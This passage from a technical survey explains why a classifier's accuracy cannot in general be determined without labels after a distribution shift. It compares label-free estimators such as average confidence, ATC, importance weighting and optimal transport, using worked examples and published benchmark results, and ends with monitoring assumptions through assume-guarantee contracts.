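The coincidence occurs for the most natural classifier, which has its threshold halfway between the curves. The corollary still holds, because one classifier with two possible accuracies is enough to make a method fail.

Weaker versions of the label shift assumption can also be enough to determine accuracy. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) lets the share of each class change by a different amount in each group, such as each age group. The error rate can still be computed, because the classifier's behaviour on each class within a group comes from the training data and the group sizes are visible. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) also lets the inputs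 typical of each class change, by a factor common to all classes. It requires, among other things, that no class's inputs can be written as a combination of the others'. Both results depend on ruling out shifts that the unlabelled data alone would allow.

### A change that leaves the inputs alone

A classifier's accuracy can change even when the kind of inputs it receives does not. Suppose a classifier sorts X-ray images of luggage into "permitted" and "prohibited". A new rule prohibits large power banks, but passengers who have not heard of it pack as before. If 6% of bags contain one and the classifier had correctly cleared them all, its accuracy falls by six percentage points when the rule takes effect, even though the images and outputs are of the same kind as the day before.

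*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why a monitor that uses only inputs and outputs cannot detect a change in the correct answers when the distribution of inputs stays the same. Every statistic such a monitor computes, including the classifier's confidence and its disagreement with a second model, is a function of the inputs, so its distribution stays the same too. In the paper's simulation of this kind of concept shift, all the indicators showed a change of exactly zero because none of them uses labels.

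*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) therefore limits label-free detection to cases where the inputs change, either alone or together with the labels. When both change, an alarm can be misleading. An employee who reads the new rule would know about the problem on the first morning. A monitor may sound later, when passengers have learned of the rule and leave their power banks at home, which changes the images but also makes the classifier's errors rarer.

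Medical records contain changes of this sort. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) found that between 2017 and 2018 laboratories switched to another formula for estimating kidney function and recorded the results under a different code. A model trained to predict a low result under the old code could be right about a patient's kidneys and still be counted as wrong. Ji and colleagues class this as label shift because the old code became rarer, but it is concept shift, because the same patient now had a different chance of carrying the label. They fixed the problem by merging six codes into one outcome, which was possible only after someone had noticed the new formula.

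### If the labels can move only a little

It is reasonable to assume that real shifts are not arbitrary. For example, a hospital's healthy patients do not all become ill while their records stay the same, so a possible accuracy of 0% is of little practical interest. This assumption can be turned into a bound on accuracy.

Suppose that for every input the probability of each label moves by at most *g* between training and deployment. Write acc_cov for the accuracy computed under covariate shift:

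$$\text{acc}_{cov}(f) = \sum_x p_t(x)\; p_s(y = f(x) \mid x)$$

Subtracting this from the true accuracy gives

$$\text{acc}_t(f) - \text{acc}_{cov}(f) = \sum_x p_t(x)\,\big[\,p_t(f(x) \mid x) - p_s(f(x) \mid x)\,\big]$$

Each square bracket lies between −*g* and *g*. The weights *p*ₜ(*x*) add up to 1, so the whole sum also lies between −*g* and *g*:

$$|\,\text{acc}_t(f) - \text{acc}_{cov}(f)\,| \leq g$$

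If *g* is 5 percentage points, the screening classifier's accuracy lies between 78% and 88%. The bound requires *p*ₛ(*y* | *x*) for every input the classifier receives in operation, so it does not cover kinds of patients absent from the training data.

Label shift can quickly make the bound too wide to use. In the example, it lowers the probability that a flagged patient is ill from 89% to 47%, so *g* would have to be 42 points. The bound would then allow any accuracy from 41% to 100%, although accuracy actually differed by six points. The same derivation also gives a bound equal to the average change in probability, weighted by how common each input is. Here that average is 20 points, still more than three times the actual difference, because the changes for flagged and cleared patients have partly offsetting effects on accuracy.

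### What could justify a value of *g*

Ji and colleagues used past labelled data to examine 1,010 prediction tasks in a large health insurer's claims from 2015 to 2020. For each task, they compared a model trained on the previous year's data with one trained on the current year's, testing both on current data. Across the whole population, the old model was clearly worse in 9.7% of tasks. An algorithm that searched for groups of patients on whom the old model did worse found such a group in 93.0% of tasks.

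A small change in the population average can accompany a very large change in a small group. In 2016, the share of patients who received nursing care in the next three months rose from 0.35% to 0.89% in the whole population, but from 16% to 55% among those recently discharged from a nursing facility. Unless the mix of patients within that group changed, the probability must have risen by at least 39 points for some of them. Years with few changes are also a poor guide to years with many, since 62 of the 98 tasks affected at population level were in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

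A fall in accuracy is too coarse a measure for estimating *g*, because a change in the inputs can also lower accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the two causes by comparing the classifier's error on the same inputs before and after the shift. This requires labels from both periods, so it can describe a past shift but not the current one.

*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) suggests that the size of the change in inputs may limit the size of the change in outcomes given the inputs. In data from studies repeated at many sites, its measure of the first was generally larger than its measure of the second. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), on consumer surveys answered by language models, uses a similar finding to choose the largest *g* worth considering, then checks whether any smaller value would reverse the conclusion. If the clinic needs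 75% accuracy, for example, the screening classifier's 83% leaves room for a *g* of up to 8 points.

This regularity is not reliable everywhere. In the luggage example, the labels changed but the inputs did not, so the rule would have given a *g* of zero. The regularity may hold for repeated studies because their organisers try to measure the same thing at every site, but no similar effort keeps a definition fixed when a legislator or an insurer decides to change it.

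Knowledge of the task may be better evidence. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) observes that people label images consistently, so shifts in computer vision mostly affect the inputs. In tables of personal data, the probability of a label given the input often changes because important variables are missing. A small *g* is therefore easier to defend for a pedestrian detector than for the screening classifier, because patients may differ in ways their records omit.

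Aggregate figures about the labels can also narrow the range of possible accuracies, even if no single patient's diagnosis is known. Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients are ill, according to a disease registry, and the classifier flags 17%. Let *t* be the share of patients who are both ill and flagged. Accuracy is then *t* + 0.83 − (0.10 − *t*) = 0.73 + 2*t*. Since *t* lies between 0 and 0.10, accuracy lies between 73% and 93%. This range depends on the registry being reliable, but requires no assumption about the kind of shift.

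In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) combine a known share of ill patients with a model of the shift. For a yes-or-no outcome, their model multiplies the odds of illness by the same factor for every patient. A factor of 1 corresponds to covariate shift, and the known share determines the factor. For the screening classifier and a share of 10%, the factor is 1/9. The resulting accuracy is 89%, the same as under label shift, because label shift also multiplies every patient's odds by a common factor.

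In one example, a model predicts death within ten years for heart patients who had surgery. The risk was 18.6% in the source group and was allowed to range from half to double that in the target group. The estimated Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Predicting 50% for everybody scores 0.25, so the model could be useful or could do worse than that constant prediction.

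### Three independent parts of the input

All these assumptions connect deployment to training. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) instead makes an assumption about deployment alone. The input must split into three parts, called views, that are independent of each other once the label is known. Among ill patients, for instance, an abnormal scan would be no more likely in those with an abnormal blood value than in those without one.

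A simplified case shows why three views are enough. Let three invented classifiers each read one view, and let classifier *i* have the same accuracy *aᵢ* on ill and healthy patients. Write *cᵢ* = 2*aᵢ* − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If *rᵢⱼ* is the share of patients on whom classifiers *i* and *j* agree, independence gives

$$2r_{ij} - 1 = c_i\,c_j$$

Suppose the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of patients. Then *c*₁*c*₂ = 0.48, *c*₁*c*₃ = 0.32 and *c*₂*c*₃ = 0.24, and therefore

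$$c_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

So *c*₁ is 0.8, and the first classifier is right on 90% of patients and the others on 80% and 70%. Two classifiers would not have been enough, because agreement on 74% of patients fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 98% and 75%.

The equations have another solution, with *c*₁ = −0.8 and accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Steinhardt and Liang point out that unlabelled data cannot show whether the meanings of two classes were swapped after training. Their method picks the assignment of classes with the lowest estimated loss, so the user must already be confident that the classifier is better than it would be with the classes swapped.

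The full method does not need equal accuracy on both classes. It also uses how the outputs of all three views vary together, and it recovers the share of each class and how each view behaves on each class. The number of unlabelled inputs required depends on the number of classes but not on the size of each input. It grows when a class is rare or when two classes produce similar outputs in one of the views. The training distribution can be entirely different from the deployment distribution.

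Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on increasingly darkened images of handwritten digits, and its estimates stayed close to the true loss. But they had built each image from three separate pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, which guaranteed the independence that the method assumes. The experiment shows that the method works when this assumption holds, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

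The assumption that the three views are independent within each class is doubtful for patients, because a severe case tends to make the blood value, the scan and the symptoms abnormal together. If three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the calculation above estimates their accuracy at 87%. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their work. Their extension allows subtypes within a class, provided the views are independent within each subtype and the classifier's outputs contain enough information to distinguish the subtypes.

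### The same limit for learning

If the clinic cannot measure the old classifier's accuracy, it might try to train a better one for its new patients. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied learners that receive labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from deployment. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, similar input distributions, and the existence of a classifier, from a limited family, that does well on both distributions. Covariate shift combined with either of the other two assumptions does not guarantee success.

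The proof for covariate shift with similar inputs uses points on a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the deployment inputs are the even-numbered points between them. Any interval contains almost the same share of both sets, so the inputs are very similar by the theorem's measure. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both sets, so no point can have conflicting labels. The even points may all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. A classifier's error rates in these two cases add up to 1, so any classifier the learner produces is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

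Even if some classifier does well on both training and deployment data, the learner may not be able to find it when the inputs differ. The deployment inputs can all lie in a region that was rare in training, where a classifier's mistakes barely affect its training error. According to earlier work that Ben-David and colleagues cite, learning can succeed if the inputs are similar and such a classifier exists. But checking that a classifier does well in deployment requires labels from deployment.

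Covariate shift was enough to identify accuracy in Garg and colleagues' analysis but contributes almost nothing in Ben-David and colleagues', because the two make different assumptions about what is known. Garg and colleagues take the exact probability of each label as known for every training input. A real learner has a finite sample in which a full patient record may never occur twice, so it has to infer that probability from other patients' records. The screening example avoided this difficulty because a flag has only two values, and every 1,000 test patients included 450 flagged and 550 cleared patients to count.

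## Estimating accuracy without labels

Because the same full patient record may never appear twice, most methods for estimating accuracy without labels first reduce each record to one number, usually the classifier's confidence. A neural network computes a probability for every class and returns the class with the highest probability. Its confidence is that probability, which lies between 50% and 100% when there are two classes.

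Each method measures a quantity on validation data (labelled cases from the training distribution that the network was not trained on) and assumes that this quantity stays the same in operation. The methods differ in which quantity they use.

### Average confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the *m* unlabelled inputs from deployment. If *f*ⱼ(*x*) is the probability that the network gives to class *j*, then

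$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{AC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j f_j(x_i)$$

A classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy if it is calibrated in deployment, meaning that it gets a share *s* right among all inputs with confidence *s*. Each group of inputs with the same confidence then has an accuracy equal to that confidence, so averaging confidence over all inputs gives the overall accuracy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies this reasoning to each output class separately. The classifier's average confidence on flagged patients then estimates the share of flags that are right, which may matter more to a clinic than overall accuracy.

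Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers usually use validation data to adjust the probabilities first. The standard adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw class scores by a number *T* before an exponential formula turns them into probabilities. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 88% without scaling and 73% with *T* = 2. The classifier's answer does not change, because dividing by *T* keeps the scores in the same order. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) sets *T* so that average confidence on the validation data equals accuracy there.

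A classifier that is calibrated on validation data can become miscalibrated in deployment even under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a hypothetical classifier has 80% confidence on every patient and classifies 90% of men and 70% of women correctly. It is calibrated on validation data with equal numbers of men and women. If the clinic later sees only women, accuracy falls to 70% while average confidence stays at 80%. Covariate shift would not affect calibration if the probabilities were correct for every record, but this is a much stronger requirement, and label shift or concept shift can make even those probabilities wrong. *Regime-Conditional Verification* therefore treats calibration as an assumption unless the developers have refitted it to current data.

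For the screening classifier with the flag as its only input, calibrated confidence is 88.9% for a flagged patient and 81.8% for a cleared one. Averaging these over current patients gives the same 83% as the earlier calculation for covariate shift.

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals for the average-confidence estimate and compares it with more complex estimates, using two-class classifiers and synthetic data with covariate shift. Average confidence performed best in many cases, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) develops a more elaborate method for two-class classifiers on tabular data and tests it on more than 900 combinations of dataset and model, using US census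 data. It gives no guarantee under concept shift or for inputs outside the range of the training data.

### Difference of confidences

A developer who knows that a network is overconfident in testing can subtract the excess instead of recalibrating. Write *c̄* for average confidence:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{DoC} = \text{acc}_{val} + (\bar{c}_{dep} - \bar{c}_{val})$$

Suppose a network has 85% accuracy and 93% average confidence on validation data, and 90% average confidence in deployment. Average confidence alone would put its deployment accuracy at 90%. The difference of confidences method subtracts the three-point drop in confidence from the validation accuracy, which gives 82%.

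The network no longer has to be calibrated, but the eight-point gap between confidence and accuracy must stay the same. Networks tend to become more overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. If confidence is 90% and the gap has widened to 20 points, true accuracy is 70%, but the estimate is 82%.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting uses the labels of the validation cases again, but counts each case according to how common its kind has become:

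$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{IW} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

The screening classifier flagged 45% of patients in testing and flags 17% in operation, so each flagged validation patient gets the weight 0.17/0.45 = 0.38 and each cleared one 0.83/0.55 = 1.51. The weighted accuracy is again 83%. The calculation is valid under covariate shift, provided that every kind of input met in deployment also occurs in the validation data. If the clinic starts to admit children and the validation data include none, weighting cannot estimate the classifier's accuracy on them.

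Cases that were rare in the validation data make the estimate unreliable even when the inputs overlap. If a kind of patient made up 5 of 1,000 validation cases but makes up 20% of current patients, each of those five cases is counted 40 times, and a fifth of the estimate depends on just five labels.

Nobody knows *p*ₜ(*x*) and *p*ₛ(*x*) for whole records or images, so the weights must be estimated. One common method, which *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) uses for comparison, is to train a second classifier to distinguish validation inputs from deployment inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, a record it rates 75% likely to come from deployment gets the weight 0.75/0.25 = 3. Another method is to sort the inputs into bins by the deployed classifier's confidence and compare the fraction of each set that falls in each bin. This method assumes that accuracy within each bin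 is the same in both sets.

### Correcting for a new mix of classes

Under label shift, the classifier's behaviour on each class is what stays the same. The confusion matrix *C* records this behaviour. Its entry *C*ⱼₖ is the share of validation cases from class *k* to which the classifier gives the answer *j*. Let **q** be the shares of the answers in deployment and **π** the unknown shares of the true classes. Then

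$$C\boldsymbol{\pi} = \mathbf{q} \;\Rightarrow\; \hat{\boldsymbol{\pi}} = C^{-1}\mathbf{q}, \qquad \widehat{\text{acc}}_{LS} = \sum_k \hat{\pi}_k\, C_{kk}$$

With two classes, this is the equation used to estimate that 10% of patients were ill and that the screening classifier was 89% accurate. The matrix has an inverse only if no class's pattern of answers is a mixture of the others' patterns. For example, if a classifier flags ill and healthy patients at the same rate, its answers provide no information about how many patients are ill.

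*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) points out that label shift also limits how far accuracy can fall. Accuracy is lowest when every input belongs to the class that the classifier handles worst. The screening classifier does worst on ill patients, 80% of whom it classifies correctly, so its accuracy cannot fall below 80% under label shift. The developers could have calculated this limit before deployment.

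Zhang and colleagues also describe an alternative that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its predicted classes. It starts with each class's share of the training data, adjusts each input's probabilities to those shares, averages the adjusted probabilities to get new shares, and repeats until the shares settle. This procedure has done better in experiments than the confusion matrix, but it requires the probabilities to be correct for every class.

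Neither version works if the inputs within a class also change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the class shares and a few input features to change together. The method assumes the shift is confined to those few features, so a new scanner that alters every pixel would violate the assumption.

### Disagreement between two trainings

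Developers can train the same network twice on the same data, with different random starting weights, and use the share of deployment inputs on which the two copies disagree as the estimated error:

$$\widehat{\text{err}}_{GDE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq f'(x_i)]$$

For two classes, the earlier equation is *e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + 2*s*, where *s* is the share of inputs on which both copies are wrong. If both copies have the same error rate *e*, then *e* = *d*/2 + *s*, so the disagreement rate *d* equals *e* exactly when *s* is half of *e*. This means each copy must be wrong on half of the inputs that the other gets wrong. If the copies share more of their errors than that, the estimate of the error rate is too low.

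Two copies of a classifier are likely to make the same errors when they share an architecture and training examples. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason disagreement between the copies can understate the error after a shift. The method also doubles the amount of training.

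### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, uses confidence only to sort inputs into two groups. It has two steps:

1. On validation data, choose a threshold *t* so that the share of inputs with a score below *t* equals the share of errors.
2. In deployment, count the share of inputs with a score below *t*. This share is the estimated error.

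$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s(x_i) < t] = \text{err}_{val}, \qquad \widehat{\text{err}}_{ATC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[s(x_i) < t]$$

The first sum runs over validation inputs and the second over deployment inputs. The score *s* can be the confidence or the negative entropy, Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) log *f*ⱼ(*x*), which is higher when the probability is concentrated on few classes. With two classes both scores rank the inputs identically, so they give the same estimate.

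The table shows invented data for ten validation patients and ten deployment patients of the screening classifier. The two halves of each row describe different patients.

| Validation: confidence | Classifier right? | Deployment: confidence | Right, by the first labels? | Right, by the second labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 0.98 | yes | yes |
| 0.97 | yes | 0.94 | yes | no |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.91 | no | no |
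| 0.93 | yes | 0.85 | yes | no |
| 0.90 | no | 0.74 | yes | no |
| 0.86 | yes | 0.69 | no | no |
| 0.82 | yes | 0.66 | no | no |
| 0.76 | yes | 0.62 | yes | yes |
| 0.68 | yes | 0.58 | no | no |
| 0.57 | no | 0.53 | no | no |

The classifier makes two errors on the validation patients, so two of their scores must fall below the threshold. Any threshold between 0.68 and 0.76 works, and 0.72 is the midpoint. Only one of the two low scores belongs to a misclassified patient, but ATC requires just that the number of low scores equal the number of errors. In deployment, five of the ten scores are below 0.72, so ATC estimates an error rate of 50%.

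By the first set of labels, the classifier is wrong about five of the ten deployment patients, so ATC's estimate of 50% is exactly right. Suppose a new guideline changes the correct diagnosis of three patients but their records stay the same. By the second set of labels, the classifier is wrong about eight patients. ATC still estimates 50% because the scores have not changed, and the other methods' estimates would not change either.

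Other methods give different results from the same ten scores. Average confidence in deployment is 75%, so the estimated error is 25%. Average confidence on the validation patients was 84.3%, so the difference of confidences method adds the 9.3-point drop to the validation error of 20% and estimates 29.3%. Even within ATC, a threshold of 0.75 would fit the validation patients equally well and raise the estimate to 60%. Thousands of validation cases would largely remove the ambiguity about the threshold, but would not show which method is more accurate in deployment.

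Garg and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why ATC can work. In it, a classifier relies on two features, one that always indicates the class and one that only usually does, like the snow in the pictures of wolves and huskies. When the second feature contradicts the first, the classifier makes errors and its confidence drops. If these contradictions become more common in deployment, errors and low scores increase in the same proportion, and the threshold stays correct. ATC can fail if the reliable feature changes as well. In the model, narrowing that feature's range of values makes ATC overestimate accuracy.

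### The experiments of 2022

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on photographs, satellite images, cell images, handwritten digits and short texts. They ran each trained network, unchanged, on many shifted datasets and compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy, which they could compute because these datasets had labels. Some shifts were artificial, such as blur or noise, and others came from newly collected images of the same classes. The hardest tests changed the subtypes within a class, as if the class "dog" contained only terriers in training and only hounds in deployment.

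The table gives the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after temperature scaling on validation data. The image results are for the DenseNet121 network, and ATC uses negative entropy.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Importance weighting | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.50 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
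| ImageNet photographs, artificial shifts | 8.51 | 7.90 | 10.12 | 6.32 | 4.89 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.46 | 10.14 | 11.05 | 9.87 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, unseen subtypes | 26.11 | 25.73 | 26.96 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subtypes | 29.87 | 29.31 | 31.53 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

ATC was the most accurate method in all six rows. Its estimates were typically off by 0.80 points on natural shifts of ImageNet, which would be good enough for most purposes. On unseen subtypes, they were off by 11 points for Living-17 and 18 for Nonliving-26. An 18-point error would make the estimate of little use to a clinic that needs 75% accuracy.

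Calibrating the classifier on validation data with temperature scaling reduced the error of the average confidence estimate on natural ImageNet shifts from 18.13 points to 6.02. Calibration did not always help ATC, whose error on artificial ImageNet shifts rose from 2.61 points to 4.89.

A more ambitious approach uses labelled data from several past shifts to learn how accuracy falls as confidence falls. Garg and colleagues fitted a line relating the two for Living-17, using shifts with familiar subtypes, and applied it to shifts with unseen ones. The average error of the difference of confidences fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points but remained above ATC's. The past shifts were a poor guide to the new ones because they contained only familiar subtypes, and the clinic would not have known this.

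Most of these tests changed the images but not the meaning of the classes, so the good results are evidence only about changes such as blurred photographs and new collections of similar pictures. They are not evidence about cases where a new guideline or luggage rule changes what the classes mean.

### A separate correction for each class

Common and rare classes can need opposite corrections to their confidence. A network trained on few examples of a rare disease tends to be underconfident when it predicts that disease and overconfident when it predicts something common. A single temperature can make confidence right on average while leaving it wrong for both groups.

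Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate temperature, confidence gap or ATC threshold for each predicted class. Their tool, MOVAL, adds these class-wise corrections to existing methods and can also average several confidence scores. They tested the corrections on 197 shifts: 95 artificial distortions of each of two photograph collections, and seven collections of skin images from other institutions. In the photograph training data, the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest.

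| Method | One correction for all classes | One correction per class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 4.45 | 2.93 |

These are average errors in accuracy points. The gain is small for two of the methods and substantial for temperature scaling combined with ATC. It matters more for other measures of performance, such as sensitivity, the share of a class's members that the classifier recognises, where the average error fell from 20.4 to 15.0 points. An error of that size would still leave a clinic with only a rough estimate of how many ill patients it sends home.

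Li and colleagues also describe the class-wise correction as robust to label shift. In a test with only the two rarest classes of photographs, it reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still very large. The error remains large because the correction matches confidence to the share of right answers among inputs that *received* the answer *j*, and label shift can change that share. The share of right answers among inputs that *belong* to class *j* stays the same. In the screening example, the share of right answers falls from 89% to 47% among flagged patients but stays at 80% among ill ones. For a classifier trained on few rare cases and then deployed mostly on such cases, the confusion matrix is therefore more useful than a better temperature.

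### Holding the mix of classes fixed

The opposite assumption is that the mix of classes stays the same while the appearance of each class changes. Zang and colleagues make this assumption for radar detectors at sea, where waves produce echoes that can hide a buoy or be mistaken for one. Rougher water changes the echoes, but the share that come from real targets need not change much.

Their method, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), starts with the network's probabilities for all deployment inputs. It then takes an equally long list of labels in the training proportions and pairs each input with one label. The cost of a pair is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to that label, and the method looks for the pairing with the lowest average cost:

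$$\widehat{\text{err}}_{POT} = \min_{\text{pairings}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(1 - f_{\text{label}(i)}(x_i)\big)$$

If the proportions were free, every input would get the label that the network considers most likely, and the result would be the error estimated from average confidence. Fixing the proportions can only raise this estimate, so POT never estimates a lower error than average confidence does. Zang and colleagues use this to explain why average confidence overstates performance, but the inequality alone does not prove that it does. For example, average confidence understates the performance of a network that is always right and always 60% confident, because it estimates an error of 40% when the true error is zero.

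Let *d* be the smallest share of the classifier's answers that would have to change for their class proportions to match those of the true labels. Correcting every error would make them match, so the true error is at least *d*. Zang and colleagues prove that the POT estimate is at least *d*/2 if the class proportions are the same as in training. An estimate based on average confidence has no such lower bound and can be near zero even when the answers' class proportions are far from the true ones.

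The screening classifier shows both the strength of this method and its weakness. If half the patients are still ill while the classifier flags only 17%, at least 33% of its answers must be wrong, so the 17% error that average confidence suggests is impossible. POT pairs the flagged 17% with the label "ill" at a cost of 0.111 each, another 33% with "ill" at 0.818, and the remaining 50% with "healthy" at 0.182:

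$$0.17 \times 0.111 + 0.33 \times 0.818 + 0.50 \times 0.182 = 0.38$$

POT's estimated error of 38% is at least possible. But if the flag rate fell because only 10% of patients are now ill, the true error is 11%. POT's estimate is then off by 27 points, and the estimate from average confidence is off by six.

The radar data suited the assumption. They came from one coastal radar in Yantai, China, which recorded 71 groups of echoes at hourly intervals over less than three days, with two buoys, passing cargo ships and an added simulated target. Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on one group, and tested each on the other 70. They sorted the results by true error rate and gave every range of error rates equal weight, so that rare severe failures counted as much as common mild ones.

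With two classes, the average error by this measure was 32.2 points for average confidence, 32.0 for importance weighting, 31.5 for the difference of confidences and 27.1 for ATC. The error was 3.8 for POT and 2.2 for a version that counts costs above a threshold, as ATC counts low scores. All methods did worse with five classes, where POT and its variant had errors of 9.5 and 6.2 points. The detectors' confidence stayed high while they failed in rough seas, the case that matters most to an operator. The comparison does not test the methods when the share of real targets rises, as it would when a fishing fleet arrives.

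### When the recorded data are wrong

Inputs can also change because the software that assembles them breaks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers really listen less, more of them will leave. But the data show the same fall in activity when the software fails to match subscribers to their listening records and fills in zero, even though nobody has become more likely to leave.

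A recording fault and a real change in behaviour require different estimators. Importance weighting assumes that the zeros reflect a real change, so it gives more weight to past subscribers who were inactive. Another method uses optimal transport to match each current record with a similar labelled record from the past, and then uses that record's label. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) shows that the resulting estimate is close to the truth if the shift approximately preserves the labels. This condition suits a recording fault but not a real change in behaviour.

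Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and their combination, and measured the average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of leavers caught:

| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
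| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well where its assumption held, but elsewhere it was less accurate than assuming the score had not changed. Assuming no change was also clearly the most accurate approach when both changes occurred together. Part of the reason may be that the two changes moved the score less in combination, since the error of assuming no change equals the size of the actual change.

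Leest and colleagues propose recreating the known fault in old labeled data. If age is missing from 60% of current records, an engineer deletes it from 60% of the old ones and fills the gaps the same way the live software does. The engineer then reweights the old records so that the features unaffected by the fault match the current population, runs the model on them and counts the errors.

They tested the combined method on twelve benchmark datasets and three further prediction tasks, with missing, outdated and wrongly converted values. For missing values on the twelve benchmarks, the average error in estimated accuracy was 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting, 5.8 for optimal transport and 3.4 for assuming no change. For the streaming service it was 3.0 points, compared with 4.9, 6.3 and 13.5 respectively. On loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change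 gave a better estimate of the F1 score than the combined method did.

These faults were simulated, and in the main experiments the researchers gave the method a correct list of the faults present. With four faults at once, the estimates got worse as fewer were identified. The reweighting also assumes that people with the same unaffected features still behave as they did before. In a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled. The drop was in the original data, without any added fault, and Leest and colleagues could not establish its cause.

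## Monitoring assumptions instead of answers

Every label-free estimate of accuracy depends on an assumption about deployment, and it can be far off when that assumption fails. Engineers who build vehicles and aircraft face a similar situation, because their proofs of safety also hold only under assumptions. One response is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs. The reasoning has three steps:

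1. If assumption *A* holds, the system meets its specification.
2. The monitor observes that *A* holds.
3. Therefore the system meets its specification.

Engineers can draw this conclusion without knowing the correct output for any input. The argument is valid, so it can fail only if at least one of its two premises is false. Engineers can sometimes establish both premises for a machine whose task they can describe exactly. For a classifier, the first premise becomes a statement about averages, and no monitor can fully establish the second.

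### Contracts with the environment

Proofs of this form belong to assume-guarantee reasoning, in which an engineer proves that a component works correctly if its surroundings behave in a stated way. The component's contract is the statement *A* ⇒ *G*, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee".

*Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that calculates distance travelled from GPS readings. The assumptions are that each reading is on its own line and consists of a time, a latitude between −90 and 90, and a longitude between −180 and 180, and that the times never decrease. If the readings meet these assumptions, the program is guaranteed to calculate the right distance.

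Engineers can prove the contract before delivery by analysing the program. They cannot prove the assumption, because it concerns whatever will supply the readings, which might be a sensor, a filter that cleans up the data or a recorded file. Somebody has to choose the source before anyone can check it, and even then the source may change. Sokolsky and colleagues therefore add a monitor, which extends the contract to

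$$(A \Rightarrow G) \;\wedge\; (\neg A \Rightarrow \text{Alarm})$$

If engineers have a model of both the component and its surroundings, they can replace the monitor with a second proof. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩ for the claim that any system which contains component *M* and satisfies *A* also has property *P*. The simplest rule for combining two components is

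$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \,\|\, M_2, P\rangle}$$

Here "true" means that no assumption is needed, and *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ is the two components running together. If *M*₁ has the property under *A*, and *M*₂ always satisfies *A*, the whole system has the property. But when *M*₂ is a camera and a large neural network, nobody can carry out the proof on the upper right, so a monitor has to check *A* during operation instead.

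### Deriving an assumption that a monitor can check

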